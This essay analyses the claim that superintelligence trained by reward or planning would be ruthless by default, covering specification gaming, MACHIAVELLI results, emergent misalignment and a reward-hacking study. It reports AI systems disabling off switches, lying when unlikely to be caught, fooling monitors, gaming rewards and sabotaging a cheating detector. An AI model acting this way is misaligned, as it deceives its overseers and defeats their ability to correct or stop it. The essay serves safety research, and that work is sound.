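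A little arithmetic shows why the particular goal hardly matters. Suppose that a machine has a probability s of reaching its goal if it stays on, and no chance if someone turns it off. There is a probability d that someone will turn it off. It could disable the switch, but there is a probability c that someone would notice and stop it for good. Its chances of success are:

if it leaves the switch alone: (1 − d) × s

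if it disables the switch: (1 − c) × s

With s at 80% and d at 25%, leaving the switch alone gives a 60% chance of success. Disabling it raises the chance to 72% if c is 10%, but lowers it to 48% if c is 40%. Because s multiplies both chances, it doesn't affect the choice, and disabling the switch is better whenever c is less than d. This is true whether the machine's goal is to make paperclips, win at chess or cure malaria.

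The calculation depends on several assumptions about the machine, and "AI" is not one of them:

- It chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal.
- It knows that someone could turn it off.
- It has some way of preventing this.
- It gives no weight to anything else, such as whether people want to be able to turn it off.

A* and MuZero don't meet these conditions. MuZero chooses moves by their expected results, but its model contains no switch and none of its moves could affect one. A person or a company might meet all but the last condition, which is one reason laws and scruples matter. An LLM agent repairing a program overnight may know about the switch and have access to it. It is less clear whether such an agent chooses its actions purely for their effects, or whether learning from human writing has led it to give weight to what people want.

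The instrumental convergence argument therefore passes the substitution test if "AI" is replaced with "a system that competently pursues a goal in a world it understands and can affect". This wording also answers part of Müller and Cannon's objection about AlphaGo, because it limits the argument to systems that understand more than the Go board. The argument is still about what would help a system reach its goal, and whether the system would do those things depends on its other goals.

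### When evidence about LLMs carries over

The reassuring argument would be much stronger if future superintelligence turned out to be an improved LLM. Liron Shapira interviewed Byrnes in 2026 and titled one part of the conversation "If Today's AI Agents are Friendly, Why Fear Future AI?" In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Shapira says he was surprised by how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. He wanted to know how much this should change his estimate of the risk.

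That is a better way to put the matter than the three-line argument, because it allows for a partial answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 40% chance that a superintelligence would be ruthless, whatever its design. Good experience with LLMs leads them to lower this to 10% for a superintelligence built from LLMs, but tells them nothing about other designs. Their overall estimate now depends on how likely they think each design is:

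| Chance that superintelligence is built from LLMs | Overall chance that it is ruthless |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% |
| 10% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 37% |

Byrnes expects superintelligence to work very differently from LLMs, which puts him near the bottom of the table. The history Woodside describes gives him some support, since the leading methods in AI have changed before. But the behaviour of LLMs is relevant even if they are not certain to lead to superintelligence, and with a 50% chance that they will, it would make a large difference.

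"Built from LLMs" can also mean different things. A future system might be trained with today's mix of imitation and reinforcement learning, or it might start as an LLM and then go through so much reinforcement learning that little of its original character remains. In the second case, today's chatbots would be weaker evidence of how the system will behave, even if the company sold it under the same name. Whether LLMs' behaviour carries over to future systems is equally uncertain for good and bad behaviour.

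### Would another word be better?

People could avoid this confusion by no longer using the term "AI". In *Naming Policy*, Chris Krycho decided to write "large language models" instead, because he thinks "AI" obscures far more than it explains and "intelligence" brings centuries of claims about human nature with it. Appleton reports that most people who work in the field rarely use "AI" and name particular techniques instead.

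The programmer Simon Willison, by contrast, defended using the term "AI". In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2024, he argued that most people don't know what an LLM is, so he had to explain the term at the start of every article. "LLM" was also becoming less exact as the models learned to handle images. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, he apologised for suggesting that others should use "AI" too. He wrote that there were good arguments against the word, but he had decided to spend his time helping people understand the technology rather than persuading them to rename it.

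Willison has a good point that in general conversation, a familiar word with an explanation is often more useful than an exact but unfamiliar one. But he also quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks that many marketers and executives use "AI" because the public misunderstands it, and one writer's careful explanation does little about that. Krycho's policy has a clear advantage in an argument about superintelligence, because readers can easily see the gap when someone writes that LLMs have behaved well and that a superintelligence will therefore behave well too.

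Willison suggested telling people that ChatGPT is "not AGI" to separate it from the machines in science fiction, and he thought nobody would dispute this. Some writers now use "AGI" loosely enough to include current LLMs, while others reserve it for something close to superintelligence, so "AGI" needs as much explanation as "AI", the term it was supposed to clarify.

Most of the proposed alternatives describe what a system can do, not how it works:

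| Term | What it refers to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | a neural network trained to predict text | how much reinforcement learning followed, and which tools it can use |
| Agentic AI | a system that takes a series of actions | how it chooses them |
| General-purpose AI | a system that can do many kinds of task | how well it does them, and whether it acts by itself |
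| Frontier AI | the most capable models at a given time | how they work, and which models will qualify next year |
| AGI or ASI | a system about as capable as people, or far more so | how it works and what it wants |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | whether it is one system or many |
| Prosaic AI | systems made by scaling up known methods | which methods, since the list of known ones keeps growing |

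"Frontier AI" and "prosaic AI" are indexicals, as Woodside says "AI" is, so what they refer to depends on when they are used. One person proposed adding a date, as in "2025 prosaic AI". That would work, but people probably wouldn't use the term in speech.

For questions about ruthlessness, it is useful to describe the source of a system's behaviour, as in "an agent that learns mainly from reward and plans ahead". Dahlgren finds it annoying to put a long description before "AI" in everyday conversation, and thinks people need a general word for machines that simulate intelligent behaviour. Both points are fair. A newspaper can put stories about chatbots and chess programs on a page headed "AI" without misleading anyone, but a columnist who predicts how a superintelligence will behave should say which systems the evidence comes from.

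## Would a superintelligence be ruthless by default?

Byrnes's claim passes the substitution test when it is stated about systems that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or planning, whatever people call them. It could still be false, and to judge it we first need to know what would make a program a ruthless sociopath, since "sociopath" comes from the study of people.

### What "sociopath" means for a program

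"Sociopath" is no longer a formal diagnosis. The nearest is antisocial personality disorder, which the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, describes as a pervasive pattern of disregarding and violating other people's rights. The patient must be an adult who had serious conduct problems before the age of 15, and must show at least three of seven signs, such as deceitfulness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Psychopathy is narrower, and psychologists usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, scoring 20 items from 0 to 2. Some items cover emotional traits, such as shallow feelings and lack of empathy, and others cover impulsive or criminal behaviour.

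Neither concept transfers easily to software, which has no childhood and may have no feelings. Many people with the clinical diagnosis also lose jobs, get into fights and can't stick to a plan, whereas the system Byrnes fears would be patient and reliable, and could be charming for decades if that served its goals. He keeps only the callousness from the diagnosis. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes a system that would lie, cheat and steal whenever that was to its advantage, and would be indifferent to whether anyone, including its own programmers, lived or died.

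He calls a system ruthless if it has no concern for people. This differs from cruelty, because a sadist wants other people to suffer, while a ruthless system would harm them only if they were useful or in the way. Ruthlessness also doesn't require single-mindedness. A machine that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

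One commenter doubted that humans pass this test, citing Caesar in Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath in the ordinary sense. He asked the commenter to imagine Alice, a retired nurse, snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know whether Alice comforts her daughter, goes to wash the dishes, or tortures her out of curiosity. Byrnes expects more than 90% of Alices to comfort their daughters. The commenter agreed that people care about others for their own sake, but thought the feeling was weak compared with other incentives. Byrnes accepts that an ASI that cared about somebody could still be callous towards humanity, which would be a different danger from the one he is arguing for.

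In this sense, a program can be a ruthless sociopath only if three things are true:

- It has some model of other beings and of what happens to them.
- It can affect them.
- It gives their welfare no weight, except as a means to something else.

A* gives no weight to anyone's welfare, but calling it callous would be about as silly as calling a clod of dirt callous. If it routes traffic past a school, it has no information about the children, because the person who set the costs left them out of the graph. MuZero's model predicts what will follow a move, including the opponent's reply in chess, but not how the opponent feels about losing. The version that compresses YouTube videos affects millions of viewers but has no information about them.

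An LLM assistant meets the first two conditions, since it has a lot of information about people and its advice can help or hurt them. The last condition is harder to check. Its replies usually take the user's welfare into account, but training that rewarded the appearance of concern could produce the same replies. As with Alice, the informative cases are those where kindness requires giving something up and nobody seems to be watching. The LLM is also distinct from the Assistant, since a model that plays a considerate character can also write lines for a callous one.

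### The argument in six steps

Byrnes's argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that founded and ran companies for years, or invented new sciences, without human help could not be acting at random. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, which in his sense means selecting actions for their expected effects, as reinforcement learning and planning do. The other is imitative learning from humans.
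3. Consequentialism turns mild objectives into extreme ones, so it brings ruthlessness with it.
4. Imitative learning does not, because the people it copies are mostly not ruthless. But it can't take a system far beyond what people already know.
5. A superintelligence would go far beyond what people know, so it must get its power from consequentialism. Either someone will invent a new kind of AI, or someone will alter LLMs until they work this way.
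6. A superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes thinks that a new type of AI is the more likely route to superintelligence, but that the route hardly affects his conclusion that a superintelligence would be ruthless by default. The words "by default" matter because he doesn't claim that a kind superintelligence is impossible. He works on how to build one and thinks that a solution probably exists.

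Byrnes's claim is still stronger than what most people who worry about AI believe. He describes a camp larger than his own, which he associates with effective altruism and Anthropic's staff, and which puts the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50%. People in that camp treat a ruthless ASI as an odd hypothetical, or as something that careless programmers, criminals or a race between companies might produce, whereas Byrnes expects competent people doing the normal thing to produce one.

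The first step is the only one that hardly anyone disputes. If starting a company took 30 decisions, each with ten options of which only one worked, random choices would succeed once in 10^30 attempts.

### Two explanations, or more?

A commenter asked where Byrnes had argued that there were only two explanations. He answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but that he doesn't expect it to lead to ASI. He added that if another approach looked promising, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable guess about research today, but it's weak support for a premise about technology that nobody has invented. Someone making the same list in 2015 could easily have left out predicting the next word on a web page.

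One of the commenter's candidates was a model that thinks about a problem for a very long time, keeps its best work, trains on it and starts again. Byrnes objects that the model would also train on its mistakes, and then build on them. Suppose that each new idea depends on the one before, and that the model wrongly accepts one idea in a hundred. A chain of 100 ideas then has a 37% chance of containing no error, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1% chance. A check that caught nine errors out of ten would raise the chance for 500 ideas to 61%. So the method might work with a good enough check, but Byrnes thinks the check would reintroduce consequentialism.

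Another candidate was scaffolding, which is ordinary software that calls LLMs at many points and stores their notes. Byrnes doubts that LLMs could make much use of whole new fields of knowledge that exist only in notes.

Another commenter pointed out that people also learn a great deal just by being surprised. A man who finds that his neighbour's cat can open the fridge has learned something without copying anyone or pursuing a goal. Byrnes could accept this, since in his account the brain learns its model of the world by prediction. But knowing what the cat can do doesn't determine how the man acts, and Byrnes's pair holds up fairly well as a list of ways to pick actions rather than ways to learn.

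Most current systems, including LLM agents, get some of their behaviour from human text and some from reward, so Byrnes needs a reason to think that reward will eventually have more influence. His thought experiment about a sealed box is supposed to provide one.

### The sealed box

Suppose someone seals millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world to live in, and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans did something similar when they invented science and industry without any outside training data, using much the same brains they had in 30,000 BC. Byrnes believes that LLMs as we know them could not do anything comparable, and that it would take a different kind of AI.

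The LLMs would need somewhere to store what they discovered, such as the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time. Byrnes imagines an LLM trained only on writing from before linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, with a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Every sentence in the book uses terms that make sense only to someone who knows the other terms. A student can get through it in a few months because her brain changes as she reads. The LLM's parameters stay the same, so it has to make sense of the book again for every token it writes. Byrnes is sure that it would fail to build on the subject. Nobody has run the experiment, but he thinks his guess is consistent with the trouble LLMs have with large programs unlike anything on the internet.

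The alternative is to keep changing the parameters. The system would then need a way to decide which new ideas are worth training on. If it accepted whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so it would need some ground truth, such as whether a machine works or a proof is valid. Byrnes says this amounts to an objective. Over the centuries, that objective would shape more of the system and human writing would shape less, until the system had lost all the decency it picked up from people.

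Levoso, a commenter who took the optimists' side for the sake of argument, replied that Byrnes was describing LLMs that imitate people badly. Humans invented writing, so perfect imitators of humans would too, and they would have something like human social instincts. Levoso asked whether a model could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, and suggested that even humans who forgot everything after an hour might be able to invent things if they took notes obsessively. Byrnes thinks they would fail. If a long line of clever people each worked on linear algebra for an hour before being replaced, none of them would have time to understand the notes, let alone add to them. Levoso's own view is closer to Byrnes's. Levoso thinks altered LLMs could probably fill the box, but their developers would probably make them ruthless by accident.

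Byrnes gave a more technical version of the argument in March 2026, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate another network as that network learns the Atari game *Breakout* by reinforcement learning, from its first random moves through a million rounds of training. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and have it continue the process. It may copy the network's play at any one stage very well, but to copy the improvement, it would have to reproduce, with fixed parameters, what the network achieved by changing its parameters a million times. A transformer can learn only what a transformer can compute, whereas a learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and find the network's learning algorithm among them.

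Byrnes makes the same point with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. An LLM can imitate Joe before and after that month, but Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learned, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has invented yet.

One reader answered that an LLM doesn't have to do all this in a single pass through its layers. Each token it writes feeds into the next pass, so a long chain of thought allows far more steps in a row. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. Byrnes thinks such notes only add pages to the textbook, and the model still has to understand them from scratch each time. The reader also argued, more persuasively, that AI research already has well-developed concepts, so automating it might not require anything as deep as inventing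 linear algebra.

Another reader pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small change in an LLM's parameters. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as the kind of learning he means, which must be able to build on itself indefinitely. He also said that if some method of updating parameters did work, the new knowledge would come from that method and not from imitation.

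I find that his case against frozen LLMs is plausible, although it rests on intuition more than experiment.

The next part of the argument is less secure. A system that trains on whatever a proof checker accepts is being trained to find valid proofs. It loses its consideration for people only if that consideration makes it find fewer proofs, or if the trait slowly fades because nothing reinforces it. Consideration would probably become a disadvantage sooner or later in a box where the systems also compete for computers and electricity, but it might not in a box that contains only a proof checker.

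### How a mild objective becomes an extreme one

Byrnes calls reinforcement learning and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", they search for whatever makes happiness most likely, which may include drugging the human by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A sales program earns 5 points for an honest pitch. A lie earns 8 points if nobody notices and loses 10 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, a lie earns on average:

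8 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 8 − 18p

This is more than 5 whenever p is below one in six. The programmer only meant to discourage lies, but training on these points favours honesty where lies are usually discovered and lying where they usually aren't.

A commenter objected that this strategy works badly in real life. Someone who pretended to care about his friends and exploited them when he could would soon have no close friends, because people read each other well and keeping up a pretence is hard work. Suppose the sales program's lies have a 50% chance of being detected in nine cases out of ten and a 1% chance in the rest. Constant honesty earns 5 points on average, and lying only in the safe cases earns 5.28. If working out which cases are safe lowers the average score by more than 0.28 points, constant honesty is better.

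Byrnes thinks it is easy to keep two stories going, as people do whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor. In his view, lying is draining because most people feel bad about it, and a sociopath wouldn't. The commenter expected overseers to improve too, since they can inspect a network's internal activity and run the same test many times. Byrnes answers that if they found a scheming model and retrained it the same way, they would get another scheming model, and if they trained it against their detector, it would learn to fool the detector. But the sum does depend on p, which developers can influence, so they have some control over how much lying a reward produces.

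However relentlessly a system searches, it can choose only among actions it can represent. Deep Blue could not have bribed a judge to beat Kasparov, because it could consider only chess moves. Byrnes agrees that this limit keeps game programs harmless, but points out that researchers are trying to build systems that act in the real world. The limit still weakens his appeal to experience. He says engineers who worked on reinforcement learning in the 2010s will confirm that their programs exploited every loophole, but those programs operated in narrow environments with no people to care about.

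In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a trained system seeks reward at all. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might end up aiming for tidy floors or full bins. It would aim for the reward itself only if it had tried something like pressing its own reward button and training had reinforced that.

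Turner's critics bring up AlphaZero, which plans towards winning, and winning is what its training rewards. One of them mocked his view as a rule that exempts every program that plans, and so would exempt a superintelligence. Turner maintained that reward is not AlphaZero's target in his sense of the word, so the dispute is partly about what "target" means. AlphaZero's search looks for positions that its value network rates highly, and it has no way to consider tampering with the record of the result. In chess, a high rating and a likely win are almost the same thing, but for an agent acting in the world, what its network rates highly could be quite different from what its programmers rewarded.

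If Turner is right, we can't assume that a superintelligence would maximise its reward by any means available, but that doesn't mean it would be kind. Byrnes accepts that such systems don't perfectly optimise their rewards, but notes that a sociopath can also make mistakes and have inconsistent wishes. He also expects training to favour the simplest thing that comes just before the reward. If a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, a system is more likely to end up wanting smiles than wanting to be nice.

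Another commenter thought the answer depends on the planner's learned evaluation of outcomes, which might respond to concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The commenter recognized that a long enough search will find plans that score well on "keeping promises" without keeping any. Search also finds plans that appear to work only because the planner's model of the world is wrong, and engineers have to solve that problem before the planner is useful. The solution might also help with promises, but less than it seems to, because an engineer can tell from a collapsed bridge that the model was wrong, and there is no such clear signal when a system has misunderstood what a promise is.

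### Why most people aren't ruthless

Humans are the best evidence for optimism, because Byrnes himself believes that they learn from reward and plan, and most of them still care about others. He thinks the social instincts behind this care are part of the brain's reward function, which evolution supplied. In an AI, a programmer writes the reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that would make the AI care about others.

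One commenter argued that developers may be able to make AIs decent without copying any particular circuit in the brain. In the commenter's view, people evolved to be decent because others checked whether they would make good allies, and developers could check AIs in the same way. Byrnes thinks this compares the wrong things. Evolution tried out different reward functions over an enormous number of lifetimes, but an AI company normally picks one by hand because it can't afford to repeat a large training run millions of times.

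Byrnes also argues that such selection would at best be neutral between honesty and scheming. If falling in love and doting on his children leads to more grandchildren, a very clever man who wants only to have as many grandchildren as possible can notice this and behave the same way. He should therefore do at least as well as a man who really loves his family. Byrnes thinks evolution produced love anyway because it couldn't build a wish for grandchildren directly into the brain, and because people aren't good enough at long-term planning to benefit from one. He doesn't think either obstacle would apply to a superintelligence in training. His argument assumes that nobody can read the system's mind, which is what the commenter hoped developers would learn to do.

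Humans show that planning and learning from reward don't always make a mind ruthless, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. They also show that whether a mind is ruthless by default depends on its reward function, so Byrnes has to argue that developers will use a bad one. His argument is good for now, since no one has proposed a reward function that reliably produces concern for people. He isn't certain that such a reward function exists for machines. Decency might also require a human body, a human community and twenty years of growing up at human speed.

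### Keeping a good character while learning

Another reply is to accept that LLMs will become much more consequentialist but train them to stay decent. One commenter thought that training for good character, both at the start and as the system kept learning, was more than 50% likely to produce something like an excellent scientist or entrepreneur with firm principles. The commenter was less confident about ASI but thought the approach might work there too.

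Byrnes asked where the data for all those later updates would come from. In his experience, people who work on LLMs assume that someone will solve open-ended learning and don't think about how. He believes that any method they specify will contain an objective, and that enough training on that objective will gradually remove the niceness.

The commenter replied that developers can keep adding niceness. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of training that all favour decent behaviour, and each century in the box adds 100 more aimed only at discovery (the numbers are invented). After 99 centuries, the original training makes up 1% of the total. If a tenth of every new batch is character training, the share that favours decent behaviour never falls below 10%. The model could also compare each update with the values it already has. People seem to do something similar when they interpret a new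 experience in light of their beliefs, and they often end up with stronger values.

This is a good answer to the claim that dilution is inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee that the character survives, because we can't infer from shares of training data which influence wins when the two conflict. A small amount of character training might be enough if the rest of the training never penalises honesty, but useless if the rest regularly rewards lying. Character training also needs some way to evaluate the model, and a model could learn to satisfy that evaluation without acquiring the intended character.

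Current models provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes says that RLVR dilutes the niceness that LLMs get from imitation, but that he doesn't know how fast. He considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes visible problems. A commenter there said the result could be either a ruthless sociopath with a few leftover human habits or an overeager, humanlike character with some ruthless instincts that it wouldn't endorse on reflection. We couldn't tell which to expect by measuring how much a model learned from imitation and how much from RLVR.

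Byrnes says he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from random parameters by RLVR alone, and got something that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably feel confused if a model's chain of thought became unrecognisable in any language and the model still behaved decently. He adds that being confused would not amount to changing his mind.

### Agents that keep their goals in words

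In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that one design for AI agents, which they called a language agent, makes catastrophe less likely. It puts an LLM inside a program that stores the agent's goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences, which the LLM reads to work out what to do next. One of their examples was a simulated town of 25 such agents. Its creators gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread invitations and turned up.

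They saw several advantages. A developer can state the goal in words instead of writing a reward function, and the LLM will interpret it with some common sense. Developers can also read the agent's plans, which they can't do with MuZero's hidden states.

Byrnes could agree with most of this, because such an agent gets its abilities from imitation, but he would object that this won't last. Since 2023, developers have begun to train whole agents with RLVR, so an agent may now have both a plain-English goal in its memory and habits learned from automatic checks. The written goal no longer fully describes what the agent is likely to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a good reason to prefer language agents with little reinforcement learning, but that reason gets weaker as developers add more of it.

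A reader of Byrnes's post suggested a similar division of labour for other designs. Engineers could train a system by reinforcement learning, throw away the part that chooses actions, and use the remaining model of the world to test plans and reject any that lead to mass death. Byrnes asked how they would read the result. The model might consist of ten million unlabelled concepts with a billion connections, and a plan might be a list of several thousand of those concepts. An agent working at human speed would consult and revise the model about five times a second, so a company that stopped to inspect every revision would lose to competitors that didn't.

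### Laboratories that start from reward or planning

Several well-known researchers are trying to build roughly what Byrnes warns about. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, has Oak Lab. In 2025 they jointly argued that AI is getting less and less out of human data, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on a user's heart rate and hours of sleep, with the user's feedback adjusting how much each one counts.

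Byrnes has replied that this leaves the main problem unsolved. A system that ruthlessly pursued good sleep readings might sedate the user or tamper with the wristband, and one that pursued good feedback might manipulate the person giving it. He finds it useful to put the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward. Even with a reward that sounds harmless, such as one for each press of an "approve" button, a ruthless system might threaten the supervisor's children to get more presses.

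Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to work on world models, which predict how a situation will change. In his 2022 design, an agent uses such a model to choose the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Some costs are built in, like hunger or pain in an animal, and the agent learns to anticipate them. LeCun wants to use reinforcement learning as little as possible. Byrnes's argument still applies to the design, because the agent plans, and writing down a cost that produces concern for people is no easier than writing down a reward that does. Byrnes also counts brain-inspired projects among those taking the dangerous route, including work at Astera, his own employer.

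The market rewards good behaviour under present conditions, which is all that customers can observe. Some readers expect this to be enough, because customers won't buy a robot that hurts them, so companies will have to learn how to make each new kind of AI behave before it becomes very powerful. Byrnes agrees that early systems would be helpful, because even a ruthless system benefits from being helpful while people can still switch it off. But that helpfulness could end if circumstances changed and betrayal became advantageous, which is also why anyone choosing a business partner cares whether the partner's kindness is real.

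The market may even push the other way. Byrnes thinks AIs that can work out new things without human help would be worth a quadrillion dollars, so somebody will keep trying to build them. Another reader hoped capable and fairly harmless LLMs would do the safety research first. Byrnes replies that capable and fairly harmless humans could be doing that research now, but perhaps a thousand times as much effort goes into making reinforcement learning agents more powerful as into making them safe.

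## Ruthless behaviour observed so far, by kind of system

Byrnes's argument is about systems that nobody has built, but researchers have recorded bad behaviour in existing ones for about a decade. These include robot arms, agents that play text games, chatbots and hacking agents, and their developers trained them in very different ways. Many famous examples aren't evidence of ruthlessness in Byrnes's sense, because the system had no information about people.

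### Programs that learned from reward alone

Researchers tried to teach a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the program for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. If each block is 2 cm tall, that face is 2 cm above the table when the red block sits on the blue one, and also when the red block lies upside down on the table. Flipping the block is much easier than stacking it, and the program learned to flip it.

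*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this case, one of about 60 they collected at DeepMind. The paper defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and attributes it to the objective, not the learning algorithm. To rule out flipping, the designers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, and it is easy to forget one of these requirements.

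The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is probably the best-known example. Players of CoastRunners earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, its program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

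In another of DeepMind's cases, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The program learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. This resembles deception, but the program could learn it without any information about the judges, as long as they approved when the hand was in that position.

None of these programs could have wronged anyone, since they had no information about people. We also can't use the collection to estimate how often reward leads to bad behaviour, because it lists only the cases where something went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's admired 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol on the same spectrum as the flipped block, since people expected neither solution. Their most relevant point for later systems is that a better learner will find loopholes that a worse one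 misses, so objectives have to become more exact as algorithms improve.

### Reward-trained agents and language models in the same games

Text adventures contain characters who can be hurt. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions in each scene, and labels mark the actions that involve lying, killing, stealing or gaining power. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, the agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical limits achieved the most goals and behaved worst. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving its goals and behaving ethically.

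In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a newer comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate RL agent on each game for 50,000 steps. Their LLM agent used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and had no practice on the games, but its prompt listed the achievements to aim for. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that random play scores 100.

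| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RL | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 | 164 |
| RL with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 106 |
| LLM | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 | 101 |
| LLM told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 | 99 |

The LLM agent behaved much better than the RL agent, but it scored barely more than random play, so we can't learn much from these games about how ruthless it is. Llama 2 was also an old and small model by 2025. The comparison is fair evidence that training on points alone makes an agent behave worse in these games, but poor evidence that a capable LLM would behave better.

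Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience" was a second model that estimated how harmful each action was. During training, it subtracted a penalty from the value of harmful actions. The agent kept 93% of its points, and the number of violations it committed beyond those of random play fell by about nine tenths. So in these games, developers could make a reward-trained agent behave far better by changing what it was trained to value. This was possible because people had already labelled the harms. A stronger learner in a less familiar setting might find harmful actions that the second model didn't recognise.

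Mujtaba and colleagues developed a way to change an agent's behaviour without training it again. They trained classifiers to recognise kinds of misconduct and combined their advice with the RL agent's preferences:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × RL agent's probability + α × classifiers' probability

Suppose the RL agent would steal a horse with a probability of 90%, and the classifiers assign stealing a probability of 20%. If α, the weight on the classifiers, is 0.5, the combined probability of stealing is 55%. If α is 0.8, it is 34%. In the games, an α of 0.5 reduced violations to the level of random play but lowered the score from 29.7 to 15.6.

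Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agent with the artificial conscience towards misconduct, which brought killing and deception back close to the original agent's level. Steering an agent away from killing could increase deception, probably because lying is often the milder alternative in the games.

### Personality questionnaires

LLMs can answer questions about themselves, so researchers have given them the personality tests that psychologists use on people. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether the answers predict behaviour. They gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism, and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many cards to turn over when most earn points and a few lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma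 and then sees a user disagree.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to play an agreeable character greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on whether it gave in to the user. In the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links went in the human direction, so the connection may get stronger in larger models.

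Han and colleagues also compared six small base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their ratings varied less between runs. The questionnaires may therefore mostly measure how developers have taught the Assistant to talk about itself.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on four traits. It based its scenarios on the same statements that the models had rated, which made the test easier to pass. The models that rated themselves highest on a trait were often not the ones that showed it most.

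A chatbot's rating of its own psychopathy, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat people. These studies also didn't test whether the models would harm someone for a large gain, which would give the best evidence about ruthlessness.

### Bad behaviour that spreads beyond its training

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

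Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure examples to use in a class. That model didn't become malicious, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Neither model's training on the code used rewards. The first model probably became malicious because someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's programs is usually a bad person, and a model that learns to write as this character also learns to express the character's other opinions.

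The model in this experiment is a poor example of what Byrnes fears. It answered most questions normally and had no opportunity to harm anyone. Its answers to the testers also included plans for tyranny, which a ruthless planner would hide.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a similar effect of reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but its behaviour also got worse on tests where cheating earned nothing. When they asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats but not in all of its work as an agent.

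Anthropic also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model cheated as much as before and received the same rewards, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As in Betley's classroom example, the effect depended on what kind of character the behaviour implied. The experiment still differs considerably from ordinary practice, because Anthropic supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks it knew the model could cheat on.

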